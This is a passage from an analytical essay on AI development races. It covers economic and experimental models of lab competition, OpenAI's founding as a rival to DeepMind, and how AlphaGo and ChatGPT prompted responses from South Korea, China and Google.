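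A new laboratory, however, usually brings new money and does not just divide up what the industry already had. In this model, more money for each company always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger depending on how many companies there are. If one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and in some circumstances a cautious, publicly funded entrant makes everyone better off. The difficulty for a private laboratory that promises to be careful is convincing its rivals, since they will respond to what they expect it to do.

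Gan's results depend on where the danger is assumed to come from. If the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories, each new laboratory makes all of them race harder. If each laboratory adds a danger of its own, the others may slow down when one joins, yet in Gan's worked cases the total risk still goes up. An entrant could then make the world less safe through the risk it adds directly, without making any rival hurry.

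Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly if they all published their capability findings at once, because none of them could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams learn how strong a rival is but do not get its methods, so the leader keeps its lead. Gan warns that real open releases come late and leave things out, so a company that publishes some of its work can't count on slowing the race.

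### People in a simulated race

The models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment on how people behave. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338.

Each participant played the head of a company racing against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. The players also earned money each round:

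| Your choice | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

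Over nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent would earn 121.6 units before any setback. Allowing for the setback, that player would earn about 109 units on average in the 10 per cent group, but only 12 in the 90 per cent group.

Neither of the two results the researchers had predicted appeared. People played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, people played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

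The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. But this effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the kind of regression the researchers had planned in advance.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one full regression, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cut-off. The p-value was 0.113 in the other full regression, which left out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead went with more unsafe play instead. Players also fall behind by choosing Safe more often than their opponents, so their position partly reflects what sort of players they are.

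The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that one competitor's haste spreads to another, and less to the idea that falling behind causes recklessness. It can't show what happens when a competitor joins, because every participant had a rival from the start. To test that, an experiment would need to have people start developing the technology alone, then introduce a competitor for half of them partway through.

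The experiment also differs from AI development because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company. Some participants might have been more careful if other people's lives had been at stake instead of their own £2, and others might have been less careful. Participants also had two minutes for each choice, while a company's directors have months to consult colleagues.

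Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same kind of race with two to five competitors, but their players were language models. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the group grew, and the pattern differed between models. Some of the models could state the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. They are therefore poor stand-ins for company boards, and the researchers do not offer them as a replacement for human participants.

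### How racing can make an opponent race

The instructions told the experiment's players that they were in a race. Companies and governments have to judge for themselves whether they are in one, and someone else's behaviour can convince them that they are. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point central to its case against racing. The paper is mainly about states, and it argues from self-interest rather than morality. It uses "racing" to mean acting chiefly to reach AGI before anyone else.

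Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the usual argument for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets 3 units of benefit. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is then better whatever the other country does. They lower the benefit to each country when both race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risks of losing control of AI and of nuclear war. They also lower the lone racer's benefit from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not let a country dominate the others, which could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

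Even with these changes, racing never does worse than holding back. It gives the same payoff of 3 if the other country holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other country races. The case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that a country's choice affects what its opponent does. The argument for this claim is that a country that races may persuade its opponent that it must also race to avoid being dominated, or that an agreement to hold back is hopeless, while a country that does not race can still use deterrence and offers of cooperation to stop its opponent.

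Whether holding back is the better choice depends on how much it lowers the opponent's chance of racing. If the opponent is 90 per cent likely to race when a country races, racing is worth 1.2 units on average. Holding back is worth more only if it brings the opponent's chance of racing below 60 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting weight on the exact payoffs, which they chose only to rank the outcomes, but with any similar payoffs restraint would need to have a substantial effect on the opponent. They argue that it would, but they do not measure the effect.

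This argument rests partly on the observation that no race to AGI was under way in 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. If nobody is racing yet, a country that starts because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause the race it feared. This evidence mostly concerns states, and companies could already have been racing each other while their governments stood back. The argument is also weaker once an opponent has committed to racing, because restraint can then no longer prevent a race, though it might still slow one.

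A company joining the field may have no intention of racing, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, and still cause a race if an incumbent believes it intends to. Its founders have some control over what the incumbent believes. They can announce that they mean to be first, or say what they would do to avoid a race and make commitments that would hurt them to break. Finding out whether an incumbent actually changed its plans requires its budgets, its release dates and what its leaders told one another at the time.

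## OpenAI's founding as a response to DeepMind

Much of what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another in 2015 is public because Musk later sued the company and the lawsuit put their emails into the court record. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with messages that OpenAI released in its own defence. Much less of what DeepMind's leaders wrote is public, so it is easier to establish what OpenAI's founders wanted than what effect they had on DeepMind. The two sides chose the emails for a legal fight, and some are redacted, so a subject's absence is only weak evidence that nobody discussed it.

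### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Musk was an early investor in DeepMind. According to R&D World's timeline *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Hassabis visited Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2012 or 2013 and heard him describe Mars as a refuge if civilisation on Earth collapsed. Hassabis replied that an advanced AI could follow people to Mars and destroy a colony there too. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the technology.

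When Google moved to buy DeepMind in late 2013, Musk and another investor, Luke Nosek, tried to arrange a rival bid. During an hour-long video call, Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. The bid failed, and Google bought the laboratory in January 2014 for about $500 million. Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. The council met once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless.

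The purchase and the failed bid are well documented, but Musk's account of his motive needs more care. Robertson (2026), reporting from the courtroom for The Verge, quotes him telling the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "species-ist", meaning someone who unfairly favours humans over digital minds. Musk was by then seeking up to $150 billion in damages and describing a conversation from a decade earlier. The 2015 emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before they fell out.

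### The plan to get there before Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what a successful start-up pays. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

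A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed to everything. These two emails are the strongest evidence in the case because they are private, date from before the laboratory existed, and show that its founders meant to overtake Google. This comes close to what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call racing, which is acting chiefly to reach AGI before anyone else.

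The founders did plan some safeguards. In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. It would have limited the direct risk from OpenAI's own systems, but not the risk that Google would react badly to having a competitor.

Greg Brockman, another founder, came closer to addressing that problem. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. Musk liked Brockman's draft announcement but thought a $100 million budget would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give.

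### The launch and the fight over staff

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would try to kill the new laboratory by making "massive counteroffers" to everyone in it the next day. He also said DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at the field's main conference. He asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay at OpenAI by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

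Altman was passing on hearsay about a rival's plans, so the email is weak evidence of what DeepMind did, though it is good evidence of what he believed. OpenAI's reaction is clearer. Brockman wrote the following February that the founding team members were first offered $175,000 each. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised every offer by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore counter-offers. Brockman also listed some offers from other companies, including one of $250,000 a year from DeepMind to John Schulman, but didn't say whether DeepMind made it before or after the launch.

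Even if DeepMind made every counter-offer that Altman feared, that would not amount to acceleration, because a laboratory that pays more to keep a researcher has the same researcher and less money. The counter-offers would show only that DeepMind had noticed its new competitor and wanted to weaken it.

The emails contain much better evidence that in early 2016 DeepMind was the first developer and OpenAI the rival responding to it than of the reverse. In February 2016, in an email that OpenAI later published, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to work with a "high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant in six to nine months. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

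Musk still feared DeepMind after he lost confidence in OpenAI. In January 2018 he told his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google, and he left the board the next month. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at zero without a dramatic change.

### Hassabis's hope for a single project

According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of powerful AI by gathering the best developers into one team at a secluded research centre, to concentrate on building superintelligence safely. Hassabis thought he had lost this chance, and Mallaby writes that for people who believed in the plan, OpenAI's founding was like the Fall, with the serpent bringing evil into the garden.

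Hassabis also had a more ordinary reason to be angry. He had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who later put money into OpenAI, to the safety meeting at SpaceX. In Mallaby's account, they betrayed him by using what they learned there about DeepMind's intentions.

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis, so the book is good evidence of how Hassabis saw these events, but weaker evidence that the single project would have happened. Mallaby reports that the idea came up in conversation from time to time, not that anyone agreed to it. Google itself did not merge DeepMind with Google Brain until 2023. Facebook had its own laboratory and had tried to buy DeepMind. Altman also wanted a Manhattan Project, but one that Google did not own. Several people liked the idea of a single project but disagreed about who should run it.

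Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thinks far more was lost. He wrote on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and ended a "nascent spirit of cooperation". Big Think quotes him telling the podcast host Ezra Klein that he realised on the day of the launch that humanity probably would not survive.

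His tweet started a debate, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, on the forum LessWrong. One participant argued that OpenAI had turned one leading laboratory into two, which are much harder to coordinate, but conceded that more laboratories would plausibly have appeared before coordination became urgent. Another doubted that cooperation would have lasted the next six years even without OpenAI. A third pointed out that countries can barely cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and expected AI to be harder because it costs less to develop and moves faster.

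On the known facts, the doubters have the stronger case, although early cooperation went beyond Hassabis's hope and a council that met once. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on priorities for AI research, which DeepMind's three founders and Musk signed along with many others. But the letter did not commit any laboratory to slow down or to join a single project. It is fairer to say that OpenAI's launch ended a chance of close cooperation than a working arrangement. Even a small chance can be valuable, though. If the single project had a 5 per cent chance of happening and would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, losing that chance added half a percentage point of risk.

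### How much faster DeepMind worked

None of this shows that DeepMind sped up. Google hurried after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as Brian Merchant recounts for the AI Now Institute, but there is very little evidence about the seven years before that.

DeepMind's spending is one clue to whether OpenAI's founding affected its growth. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016 and might by then be about $500 million a year. If he was right, DeepMind roughly doubled its spending in the two years after OpenAI's launch. But DeepMind was growing anyway, and its parent company, which made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, could easily afford the increase. Attributing any of the growth to OpenAI would require knowing how much Google had planned to spend on DeepMind before OpenAI launched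 in December 2015.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI did not worry DeepMind much. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering that relied on brute force rather than intelligence. Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI systems would improve with size, and for a while it fell behind. If DeepMind had seen OpenAI as a serious threat, it would probably have copied OpenAI's approach sooner. And if Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, thought at the end of 2018 that it was irrelevant to Google, Google may well have thought so too.

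The evidence that OpenAI enabled DeepMind is firmer. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms to produce its "parkour" results, in which simulated bodies learned to run and jump over obstacles. Six months later Karpathy warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Nobody has estimated how much time OpenAI's research saved DeepMind, and one algorithm may have saved very little.

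### Musk's admission and the split that produced Anthropic

In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had a near-monopoly on AI. He said that OpenAI's creation and Anthropic's later departure from it had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the interview, attributes this quotation to the interviewer. But the speaker says he created OpenAI, and The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) attributes the statement to Musk.

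Musk's admission that the project he helped found had the opposite effect from the one he wanted carries some weight. But he never worked at DeepMind and gave no details of how its plans changed. He also drew the convenient conclusion that all roads lead to faster AI and he might as well "join the club". He had already done so in March 2023 by setting up his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that his decision to look on the bright side of AI suits his own interests.

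"Knock-on effects" also covers several different things. OpenAI's own models advanced the field directly, without depending on a rival's choice. Google, a rival, sped up in response to ChatGPT. In 2021 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela left with five colleagues to found Anthropic, which is a third kind of effect. The group had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the models behind ChatGPT. They had become convinced that larger models would keep improving and that developers had to build safety in from the start. R&D World quotes Dario Amodei as saying that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. Musk said in the same interview that they left because they had lost trust in Altman.

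Anthropic's founders met at OpenAI, learned there how to build large models, and left because they disagreed with how it was run, not because they were competitors alarmed by a launch. This makes it much easier to show that OpenAI's founding led to Anthropic than that it sped up DeepMind, since nobody could have left a company that did not exist. Some of the seven founders might have started a laboratory anyway, perhaps from Google, where Amodei had worked. But OpenAI's founders could hardly have predicted this particular split in 2015, and how far back responsibility extends is a separate question.

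Musk said that he did not *intend* the acceleration. The News International reported that he "never anticipated" the effects, which is a different claim. Like the detective who tells Omar the truth, he could be to blame for ignoring a risk he saw, even though he did not want the result. If he could not have foreseen the acceleration, he has a much better excuse.

### One company's monopoly as the greater danger

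The founders' main defence is that they were preventing something worse. Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI because the wise course was to make sure that no one company or person controlled AI. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman described OpenAI's goal as avoiding "an AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis could create. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a stronger claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator".

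The emails show that the founders feared this, not that Hassabis planned it. The fear was not foolish, because whoever ran a single project that built the first superintelligence would have had enormous power, however good their motives, and Google would have owned the result. Hassabis regarded a single project as the safest way to build AI, but Musk thought it would mean one man's rule over everyone else.

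The email about dictatorship also weakens the defence. Sutskever and Brockman wrote it to stop Musk from gaining "unilateral absolute control" over AGI through a new company structure. They told him it made no sense to set up a laboratory to prevent a dictatorship and then give it a structure in which he could become the dictator. A second laboratory protects the public from a monopoly only if its leaders are under better control than those of the first. Less than two years after OpenAI's launch, two of its founders doubted that its leaders would be.

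In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a second team is more dangerous when there is more enmity between the teams. Musk thought a victory for DeepMind would be "really bad news", so the enmity was high on at least one side. The more the founders feared DeepMind, the more reason they had to enter the race, and the more dangerous that race would be.

The defence would be strongest if OpenAI could have restrained Google without alarming it, but a laboratory too weak to alarm Google is probably also too weak to break its monopoly. If a weak laboratory also publishes its methods, it helps the leader go faster without restraining it. Karpathy thought in 2018 that OpenAI might be in this position.

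### Whether a race was coming anyway

In his first email, Altman started from the premise that nobody could stop AI. Mallaby is inclined to think that a race was inevitable too, and some evidence supports this view. Google, Facebook and Microsoft all had active AI laboratories in 2015, and in 2017 China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Even if somebody would have developed advanced AI anyway, a second laboratory might not have set out to beat DeepMind to it as early as 2015. If the next such laboratory would otherwise have appeared in 2018, OpenAI's founders brought the rivalry forward by three years. Concern about China does not explain their decision either, since nobody mentions China in the published emails until July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plans.

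People who believe that a race is inevitable can help start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about countries, and it also applies to Altman's reasoning. He assumed that the only open question was who would be first, and did not ask Musk whether Google would go more slowly if nobody challenged it.

### What the founders could have known and done in 2015

The published emails from 2015 deal with pay, control, publicity and recruitment. DeepMind's reaction comes up only on the day of the launch, as a threat to hiring, and nobody asks whether Google might cut back on safety to stay ahead. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they "have not been seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed arrogant. The admission shows carelessness, and makes it unlikely that they had foreseen a dangerous race and accepted it.

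OpenAI's founders had enough information to consider a dangerous response. They believed that Google had a near-monopoly, and they meant to overtake it. Economic models of patent races suggest that a company reacts most strongly to its first serious rival. But OpenAI began with about a dozen people, so the founders could reasonably have expected no great reaction for years. In 2015, they should have foreseen a modest chance of a dangerous response, and only if OpenAI succeeded.

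The founders received an early warning about enabling others. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that making AI open to everyone could increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing its work was the right strategy for now, at least for recruiting. Musk replied, "Yup."

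Competitive pressure does not excuse the decision to found OpenAI. Altman had a successful investment business and Musk ran two large companies, so neither would have suffered much by staying out. They can argue only that founding it was necessary because the harm they risked was smaller than the harm of leaving Google unchallenged. That argument requires comparing the two harms, and the emails contain no such comparison.

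Joining the field was not in itself a provocation, since it was neither a threat nor an insult, and Brockman's talk of a neutral group was meant to calm people. Two of the founders' actions are harder to defend. Musk chose the figure of $1 billion so that OpenAI would look like a serious competitor to Google, and according to R&D World he eventually gave about $38 million. He may have meant his promise when he made it, but anyone at DeepMind who believed the announcement would have overestimated their new rival. If Mallaby is right about the SpaceX meeting, Musk and Hoffman also betrayed a confidence, which would have made Hassabis less willing to cooperate with OpenAI later.

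The founders had tried some gentler methods. Musk had bid for DeepMind and sat on its safety council, and in May 2015 he warned President Obama about AI in a private meeting. Altman and Musk could also have published a letter in favour of regulation before starting the laboratory. They were considering one in June, but Altman advised holding it back until the laboratory was under way.

OpenAI's founders could also have told DeepMind that they were willing to merge. By 2019 OpenAI was saying publicly that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if this reduced its investors' profits, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. Hassabis might well have refused such an offer at the launch, since he was angry and Google owned his laboratory. But the founders would have lost little by making it, and it would have given DeepMind a reason not to hurry.

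## AlphaGo, ChatGPT and other releases that moved rivals

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's founding changed DeepMind's plans. Several later cases have better evidence, because a company or government announced that it was responding to somebody else's AI system. These announcements still need checking, because a president seeking research money or a chief executive who wants staff to work harder has reason to name a threat whether or not it changed anything. The best evidence is a plan that the responder made before the release and changed after it. It also matters how soon the response came, what else could explain it, and whether the first developer wanted a response.

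### AlphaGo and South Korea

AlphaGo was DeepMind's program for playing Go, an ancient Chinese board game. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. After one of Lee's defeats, "many people drank alcohol," according to a Korean newspaper's Go correspondent quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*.

Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million in funding for AI by 2020. According to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, she said Korea was "ironically lucky" because it had learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

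Park named the cause plainly, but no government designs a programme of that size in two days. According to Gizmodo, the research institute at its centre was reportedly already in preparation, and AlphaGo sped it up. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* explains that private companies would set up the institute and the government would then pay for its core research. Officials had probably discussed this arrangement with the companies before the match.

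Park's government had another reason to spend. The founder of the World Economic Forum had popularised the idea of a "fourth industrial revolution" a few months earlier, and Korea Exposé recounts that Park's administration wanted Korea to lead in technology instead of following quickly. So the match probably brought the announcement forward and may have raised the sum, but it did not create the government's interest in AI.

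Announced sums are also a poor measure of acceleration. Park's figure comes to about $170 million a year, whereas Korea Exposé reports that the government invested about $18 million in joint AI projects with companies after the match. The two figures may cover different things, but we can't assume the larger sum was spent.

Even if AlphaGo caused all the spending, the spending probably added little risk of catastrophe. Korean companies were not close to building the most advanced systems, and analysts later told the South China Morning Post that the companies were far behind China and the United States.

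DeepMind does not seem to have wanted any government to respond. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis says he valued AlphaGo mainly for its methods, which he hoped would work on other problems. After returning from Seoul, the team started AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. DeepMind chose to play a national hero in public, so it must have expected publicity, but a national research fund was much harder to foresee. IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 without prompting a comparable increase in public funding.

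### China's plan of July 2017

A more consequential claim is that AlphaGo set off China's national AI programme. The State Council, China's cabinet, signed *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) on 8 July and published it on 20 July. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, calculates that the plan's 2020 target meant a tenfold increase in the core AI industry's output within three years.

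Many writers call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Some use the term for the match against Lee Sedol, as in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, and others for AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in *AI Superpowers* that the Chinese government released its national AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game.

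The order of events helps to separate these explanations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By July 2015 | The State Council lists AI among the key fields of its "Internet Plus" policy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 scientific "megaprojects", without one for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
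| February 2017 | China adds AI as a sixteenth megaproject |
| 11 March 2017 | The science minister says that officials are drafting a national AI plan |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council signs the plan |

AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie can't have started China's national AI development plan. Ten weeks before the first game, the science minister, Wan Gang, said that work on the plan was under way and announced a special fund, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017). The plan was signed only six weeks after the last game. That is very little time for a document that had to satisfy many parts of a complex bureaucracy, as *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes it. The match may have encouraged officials to finish the plan or to publicise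 it.

The evidence is stronger for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Ding reports that two professors who advised on China's AI plan called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a Sputnik moment that made officials reconsider their strategy at once. Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their 2016 peak just after the match. In April 2016, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI* (Liu, 2017) reports that Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, mentioned AlphaGo's success when he called for such a strategy in March 2017.

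But the Sputnik story has fewer independent sources than its popularity suggests. Ding, Quartz and Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) all took it from the New York Times, which got it from two unnamed professors. The professors' testimony is valuable because they took part, but the three retellings add no further evidence.

China had also begun promoting AI before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. China Daily's *Internet Plus strategy sets development direction* (2015), published eight months before the match, lists AI among the key fields of the Internet Plus policy. *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016), translated by CSET, shows that government agencies wrote the plan to carry out the 2015 policy, though it came out two months after the match.

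The list of megaprojects is even harder to reconcile with an immediate change of strategy in March 2016. Officials left AI off the list they announced that July, though they may have settled it earlier. They added AI only in February 2017, four months after the first White House report.

Those reports are a serious alternative explanation. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) finds the same recommendations in the American and Chinese documents: more long-term research funding, more trained specialists, cooperation between government and companies, and spending to reduce AI's risks. The documents also resemble each other in many details. CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) confirms that Chinese government organisations routinely translate and study American reports on AI. If the reports influenced the plan, the United States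 government was also a first mover, through the policy advice it published.

China also had domestic reasons for the plan. Creemers and colleagues describe a science ministry that was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the plan to a wider economic strategy of finding new sources of growth. Given these other causes, China would probably have adopted a national AI plan without AlphaGo, perhaps later or with lower targets. AlphaGo is a better explanation for the attention AI received from officials and the public than for the plan's contents, which the White House reports explain better.

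Some accounts also give the plan too much credit for investment in 2017. China's share of the world's investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, and Kai-Fu Lee presents that investment as a response to the government's call. But the plan came out in the second half of July, so it can't explain what investors did in the first half of the year.

It is uncertain whether the plan made a catastrophe more likely. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation, which are far from superintelligence. The plan also called for laws, ethical rules and safety supervision, which Creemers and colleagues considered unusually far-sighted.

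The plan did alarm Americans, however. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. So a demonstration by a Google laboratory may have contributed to a Chinese plan that helped American companies argue against regulation. DeepMind could hardly have predicted these effects when it arranged the match in Seoul.

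### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the following March that he had not issued one himself, but Google's actions matter more than the label.

In January 2023 the same newspaper described an internal Google presentation with plans to unveil more than 20 AI products that year and to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept in releasing them. A "Green Lane" would speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. This is the best piece of evidence in any of these cases because it shows a company deciding both to hurry and to take more risk.

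Google could move quickly because it already had the technology. It had shown a conversational system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had let the public try only limited versions. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to be more conservative than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. ChatGPT therefore increased Google's motive to release a chatbot much more than its ability to build one. It may also have shown Google that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes.

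Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tested Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar", and that another had asked the company not to launch it. Bard was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but Google had learned to overrule its reviewers when a competitor was ahead, and might do so again with a much more powerful system.

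Google faced pressure from Microsoft as well as from ChatGPT. The day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented a new version of its search engine Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would come out and show it could dance, and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

First movers seldom admit so openly that they want a rival to react. But Nadella was talking about Bing, and Google had begun to hurry two months earlier. He also wanted Google to have to defend its search business, which doesn't mean he wanted it to cut its ethical reviews. Still, the press had already reported Google's caution and its plan to accept more risk, so he had good reason to expect that Google would be less careful if it moved faster. If it was wrong to push Google in that way, he can't excuse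 himself by saying he only wanted it to speed up.

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "research preview", and some of its staff later said that its popularity astonished them. So OpenAI probably expected Google to respond, but not on the scale it did.

It is unclear how much sooner Google acted because of ChatGPT. Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "a few months down the line", and that its version had still had too many problems. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, Google would have launched at about the time it did, since Bard opened to the public less than four months after ChatGPT. If he was counting from Bard's release, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by a few months.

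Hassabis has implied a much longer delay. He told the Guardian in 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and produced more scientific work like AlphaFold. Five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn", as quoted in a LessWrong book review.

Both men spoke in hindsight, and each account flatters the man who gave it. Pichai has a reason to show that Google was paying attention, and Hassabis to show that he was careful. Hassabis also ran DeepMind, not Google's products, so his preference does not show what Google would have done, though its long delay with LaMDA supports him to some extent. The merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 probably mattered more to the later race than Bard's release date. By June 2026 Hassabis was telling his Stanford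 audience that AI had arrived in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history.

According to Singer and Sheehan, ChatGPT also shocked Chinese leaders who had believed that their companies had largely caught up with American ones. In April 2023 the Chinese internet regulator drafted very strict rules for systems like ChatGPT, including a requirement that all training data be true and accurate. By July it had softened them, after scholars objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied. But China's economy was also in serious trouble, and the United States had restricted its access to advanced chips the month before ChatGPT came out. Either would have given Beijing a reason to go easier on its technology companies. Much of what the regulator relaxed concerned control over information, so the change is weak evidence that China accepted more risk of catastrophe.

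### A false rumour about Anthropic

According to a LessWrong review's summary of Mallaby's account, OpenAI had itself hurried to release ChatGPT because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Anthropic had built one, but the rumour of a launch was false.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had reported something close to this in The Atlantic in November 2023, writing that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT after the company heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. The two accounts agree on the main point, though they may draw on some of the same sources. Neither establishes how long OpenAI would otherwise have waited. It was already preparing its next large model, GPT-4, and would surely have released some kind of public chatbot during 2023.

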